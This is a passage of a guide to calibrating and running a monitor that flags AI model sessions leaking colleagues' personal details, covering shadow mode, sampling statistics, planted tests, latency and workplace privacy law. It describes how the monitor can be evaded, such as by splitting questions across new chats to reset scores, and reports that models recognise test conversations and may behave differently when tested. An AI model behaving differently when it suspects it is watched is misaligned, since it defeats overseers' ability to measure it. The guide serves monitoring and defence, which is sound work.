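Public chat logs give a first estimate of the threshold, but only a deployment's own conversations show whether the monitor works there. An operator can find out in five steps:

1. Run the monitor in shadow mode, recording its alerts without acting on them.
2. Have reviewers label a random sample of flagged sessions and another of unflagged ones.
3. Set the threshold so that reviewers have time to read every alert.
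4. Start with mild responses for a small group of users.
5. Repeat the check whenever the model, the prompt, the documents or the user group changes.

### Shadow mode

Mishra and colleagues suggest logging each turn's time, session identifier, policy version, three signals and total score. Also logging the chatbot and prompt versions makes a later change easier to explain. The operator can then try any threshold on the logged scores without rerunning the monitor.

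A week of shadow mode is probably too short. When Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the typical rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Anthropic ran its shadow test for a month, and a company should also try to include a busy period such as annual appraisals.

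Shadow mode also shows how far off the first estimate was. Cunningham and colleagues set their older pair of classifiers and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the first week of live use, the actual refusal rate was 1.4 times lower for the pair and 2.6 times lower for the exchange classifier. A company assistant's rate could instead be higher than estimated, because its users ask about colleagues far more often than WildChat users do.

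The per-message guardrail stays on while the conversation-level monitor runs in shadow mode. The operator should also decide beforehand whom a reviewer will call if they find an employee or student in danger, because people still have to act on what they find even though the monitor doesn't intervene.

### What 2,200 labels reveal

Suppose the monitor scores 100,000 sessions in a day and flags 1,000. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged sessions and another of the unflagged ones. They see the two samples shuffled together, without scores, because people look harder for harm in a session they know the monitor flagged.

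| | Sessions | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 2,000 | 1 | about 50 |

The monitor seems to catch about half of the harmful sessions, but that estimate depends heavily on the one harmful session the reviewers found among the 2,000. The estimated detection rate would have been 100% if they had found none and 34% if they had found two.

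Finding one harmful session in a sample of 2,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 276 misses among the 99,000 unflagged sessions. If the monitor caught 50 harmful sessions, its detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 98%. This range is too narrow, because the 50 is also an estimate, with an interval of 24 to 90. Reading all 1,000 flagged sessions would replace that estimate with an exact count, but it would not narrow the interval for misses.

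Accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor classifies correctly, can be high despite this problem. This monitor is 99% accurate, which is lower than the 99.9% accuracy of a monitor that never raised an alert. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of toxic comments. They recommend reporting precision and detection rate instead.

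Labelling more random sessions improves the estimate only slowly. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate the rate of missed harm to within 20% of its value. In their data, 4.1% of the comments the filter let through were toxic, so about 2,250 labels would be enough. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, the same margin would require about 192,000 labels, almost twice the day's traffic.

### Sampling near the threshold

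Missed sessions are more likely to have scored just below the threshold than far below it, so reviewers can concentrate on sessions just below it. Suppose they label 1,000 of the 4,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and 1,000 of the other 95,000, and find 10 harmful sessions in the first group and none in the second. They would then estimate that the monitor missed 40 harmful sessions among the 4,000, with an interval of 19 to 73, which is much narrower than before.

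However, even if none are found in the second group, it could still contain up to about 284 harmful sessions. Sampling near the threshold gives a better count of near misses but does little to measure harm the monitor can't detect at all. The contractor session would fall into the second group if the nine extra names had diluted its disclosure score.

It helps to form the groups with a different detector. Wei and colleagues checked their keyword filter by sorting the comments with a trained language model, which at best halved the number of labels they needed. A guard model that reads the whole transcript could do the sorting for a session-level monitor. Its mistakes don't bias the estimate, because people still label the sessions, but harm that both detectors miss is still hard to find.

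Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also sample high-scoring items more often within each group. A session that is five times as likely to be sampled as in a random draw counts as one fifth of a session in the estimate. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate as precisely as about 900 random ones. For a classifier of credit defaults, the gain was only a factor of 1.4, and on a second set of digits, sampling by score without the groups worked better. None of their six tests involved conversations, and the lowest error rate was 0.44%, about nine times the miss rate in this example.

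A sample of live traffic will still usually miss very rare harm. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

### Planting test sessions

The operator can also have testers hold harmful conversations with the live assistant and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80 of 100, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 71% to 87%. That is far narrower than the interval from 2,000 random labels, but it applies only to the kinds of harm the testers thought of, so the two estimates belong in separate columns.

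Planted sessions also have to resemble real ones, because an assistant that recognises a test may refuse more than usual, leaving the monitor nothing to detect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of ordinary safety and capability tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Starting a planted session from the opening of a real conversation helps. When Williams and colleagues did this, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use.

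Testers should ask about an invented employee the company has added to the staff directory, so that no real person's details end up in the test. The operator should remove these planted test sessions from the ordinary alert statistics.

### A threshold that reviewers can keep up with

Suppose the company's reviewers have ten hours a day, enough for 120 sessions at five minutes each. If 20 of those are random unflagged sessions, they can read 100 alerts. The operator sorts the stored scores for a busy day and sets the threshold so that 100 sessions exceed it.

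The company can use the existing labels to estimate how many more harmful sessions it would miss at the higher threshold. If 6 of the 10 harmful flagged sessions still exceed that threshold, the estimated number caught falls from 50 to 30. The company can accept this drop, hire more reviewers or have a second model screen the alerts first.

The first live responses should be easy to undo, such as asking why the employee needs the contractor's hours. The operator can randomly assign half of one department to get these questions and leave the other half in shadow mode. Comparing the two groups shows whether people answer, rephrase or give up. The operator should assign by user, because someone who gets the question in one chat and not in the next will soon learn to open a new chat.

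### Checking again after a change

A threshold holds only for the system on which the operator set it. Different changes tend to break different parts of the monitor:

| Change | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Model | Whether the monitor still recognises refusals, and whether replies have become longer |
| System prompt | Whether the assistant now volunteers more facts than users ask for |
| Documents | Whether the software recognises new kinds of facts and finds their sensitivity labels |
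| User group | How many ordinary sessions from the new group raise an alert |

Before a new model goes live, the operator can have it write new final replies to recent conversations and score the results. The test needs the same prompt, search index and tools as the live system. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect match, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

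After the release, reviewers label a fresh sample of conversations. They should use the same instructions as before, and the same version of any language model that helps with the labelling. Otherwise the operator can't tell whether the conversations or the labelling changed.

### The cost of rereading the conversation

Mishra and colleagues timed their monitor on a laptop-class processor. All times are in milliseconds.

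| | 8 turns | 32 turns | 128 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three signals, for each new turn | 73 | 407 | 1,743 |
| CRA-Net, for the whole session | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, for the whole transcript | 84 | not timed | not timed |

The paper argues for CRA-Net partly because it runs in milliseconds. But CRA-Net needs the three signals, and computing them brings the complete monitor to about 73 ms at eight turns, only slightly less than the guard model. The paper also gives a time of about 1.2 seconds per session for Qwen3Guard, but its timing table contains no measurement for that model.

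The signals get slower because the code recomputes them over the whole history at every turn. Over a 128-turn session, this takes about 110 seconds of computing in total. If each turn took about 9 ms, which is the eight-turn figure divided by eight, the total would be 1.2 seconds. Few office chats get that long, but an agent can easily make 128 tool calls.

The formulas don't require this repetition. The software can update each part from what it stored at the previous turn:

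- For disclosures, it reads only the new reply and adds any new facts to the record.
- For refusals, it keeps the last six marks.
- For CRA-Net, it keeps the hidden state.
- For drift, it can encode the new turn and mix the result into a running average, instead of encoding a summary of everything. This changes the signal, so the operator has to set its threshold again.

Cunningham and colleagues use a running average in their probe, so it needs to store only one number as the reply grows. A guard model that reads the full transcript can save time by reusing its earlier computation for the part that hasn't changed.

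The monitor's stored state can become inaccurate when a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply. The monitor should then recompute drift and refusals from the new transcript but keep its record of disclosures, because the user has already read the deleted answer.

### Before, during or after the reply

The monitor's speed matters most if the user has to wait for it. There are three places to run it:

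| When the monitor runs | Delay for the user | What the employee learns at the fourth question |
|---|---|---|
| After the reply | None | The contractor's hours, since the monitor can act only on his next message |
| While the model writes | Very little | Anything the model wrote before the alert |
| On the complete draft | The time to write and check the whole reply | Nothing, if the monitor raises an alert |

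Mishra and colleagues suggest the first arrangement for mild warnings, while Anthropic's classifiers use the second. In some of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the reply at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Stopping a reply halfway is useful against a long set of instructions, where the missing half matters, but of little use when the secret is "8:30" and comes in the first sentence.

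An operator can avoid most of the delay by holding drafts only in sessions close to an alert. In the contractor session, the disclosure score is 0.187 after the third answer, and the warning level is 0.20. If the software starts holding drafts at 0.15, it catches the fourth answer. If the monitor fails to respond, the software can let ordinary replies through and keep holding drafts in the sessions close to an alert.

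### Where a session ends

The reference procedure starts every session with an empty record. Suppose the employee asks his first two questions, then opens a new chat and asks the other two about the contractor by name. The disclosure score reaches 0.053 in the first chat and 0.118 in the second. Neither score triggers a warning, although the same four answers in one chat score 0.439.

A disclosure record tied to the account closes this gap. The monitor can restart its tracking of drift and refusals with each chat, because people normally change the subject between chats. It should also keep a session's state for as long as the user can reopen the conversation. If it deletes the state after half an hour of inactivity, an employee who returns after lunch can continue the old conversation with a reset score.

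To limit memory use in very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest keeping records only of the people with the most sensitive disclosures and those mentioned recently. They also suggest letting old disclosures lose weight over time. If a fact's weight halved every ten turns, the contractor's building would count for a quarter as much after twenty turns, even though the employee would still know where she works. It makes more sense to delete an entry when the fact stops being useful. A desk booking for Thursday can be deleted on Friday, but a home address should stay for as long as the company keeps any record for the account.

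The record is itself a risk, because it gathers the contractor's details into the kind of profile the monitor is supposed to prevent. It should therefore name only the kinds of facts, as a decision certificate does, and leave the facts themselves in the transcript. Reviewers need the transcript only for sessions assigned to them, and line managers don't need to see their staff's scores.

### What the law requires of a stored score

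In research for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, 70% of the public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive (ICO, 2023). The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* uses "worker" to mean anyone who works for an organisation, whatever their contract, so it covers contractors as well as the employee who asks the questions.

A risk score linked to an account is personal data about the person who uses it. That has several consequences in the UK:

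- The company needs a lawful basis and a clear purpose, and has to choose the least intrusive way to achieve it, according to Workplace Insight's *How employers should navigate the ICO's guidance on monitoring workers*. Scores collected to protect colleagues' details shouldn't turn up in a performance review.
- Workers must be able to find out how the company monitors them, on what lawful basis and how long it keeps the data, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. This applies from the first day of shadow mode. Another law firm, Wiggin, notes that secret monitoring is justifiable only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime.
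- If the monitoring is likely to put workers' rights at high risk, the company has to assess its impact on data protection, and workers can request the data it collects about them (Professional Security's *ICO on workplace monitoring*). The assessment should allow for people who use the assistant at home, where the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* describes expectations of privacy as significantly higher.
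- Health information needs an additional legal justification. An HR assistant that answers questions about sick leave will collect some, as will any monitor that looks for distress.

Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with serious effects, such as dismissal. ZwillGen's *Workplace monitoring guidance from the UK and comparison to the EU* describes similar protections in the UK and the EU, including a right to human intervention. A 2025 law has since changed the UK rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Asking an employee why they need a colleague's hours is unlikely to count as such a decision. Automatically locking an account the employee needs for work might count, so a person should make that decision after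 reading the transcript.

Pupils have data protection rights too, so a school needs a purpose, a lawful basis and a deletion date for its scores. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect the records that a publicly funded school, or a company acting for it, keeps about their child. A distress score stored under a student's name probably counts as such a record. Staff should therefore assume that a parent may read their notes on alerts.

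Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a face. Under that interpretation, the ban doesn't apply to a monitor that reads typed messages, but it could apply to a tutor that listens to students.

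The operator may want to keep old sessions past their deletion dates to repeat checks and compare results. A practical compromise is to delete most scores after a few weeks and keep a small set of labelled sessions with invented names and details. Planted sessions are ideal for this set because they contain no real user's conversation.

### Signs that the monitor is failing

**Alerts follow length or variety.** Longer sessions normally raise somewhat more alerts, so the operator should compare precision, the share of alerts that are correct, for short and long sessions. If long sessions raise far more alerts with lower precision, the monitor is mostly reacting to length. To test for topic variety, the operator can add a few harmless questions on unrelated subjects to a harmless session and score it again. If the score clearly rises, people who use one chat for many subjects will get most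 of the false alarms.

**Reviewers close alerts without reading them.** When only 5% of alerts are correct, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 95% of the time, so agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they read the alerts. Closing times are better evidence, because a reviewer can't read twenty turns in ten seconds. Planting sessions with known problems in the queue measures directly how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers dismiss 6 of 20 planted alerts, they are probably missing real ones too, and the estimates based on their labels are too optimistic.

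**If alerts jump after an update**, the operator can rerun the monitor on the fixed set of labelled sessions. The text hasn't changed, so any change in its scores comes from the monitor itself, such as a new version of the name recogniser. If the scores stay the same, the cause is in the live conversations. For example, a new model may write longer replies or refuse in words that aren't on the keyword list. The operator can check the stored signals to see which ones changed.

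If alerts suddenly stop for a week, the monitor may have stopped receiving replies. Planting one session a day that should always raise an alert would reveal this by the next morning.
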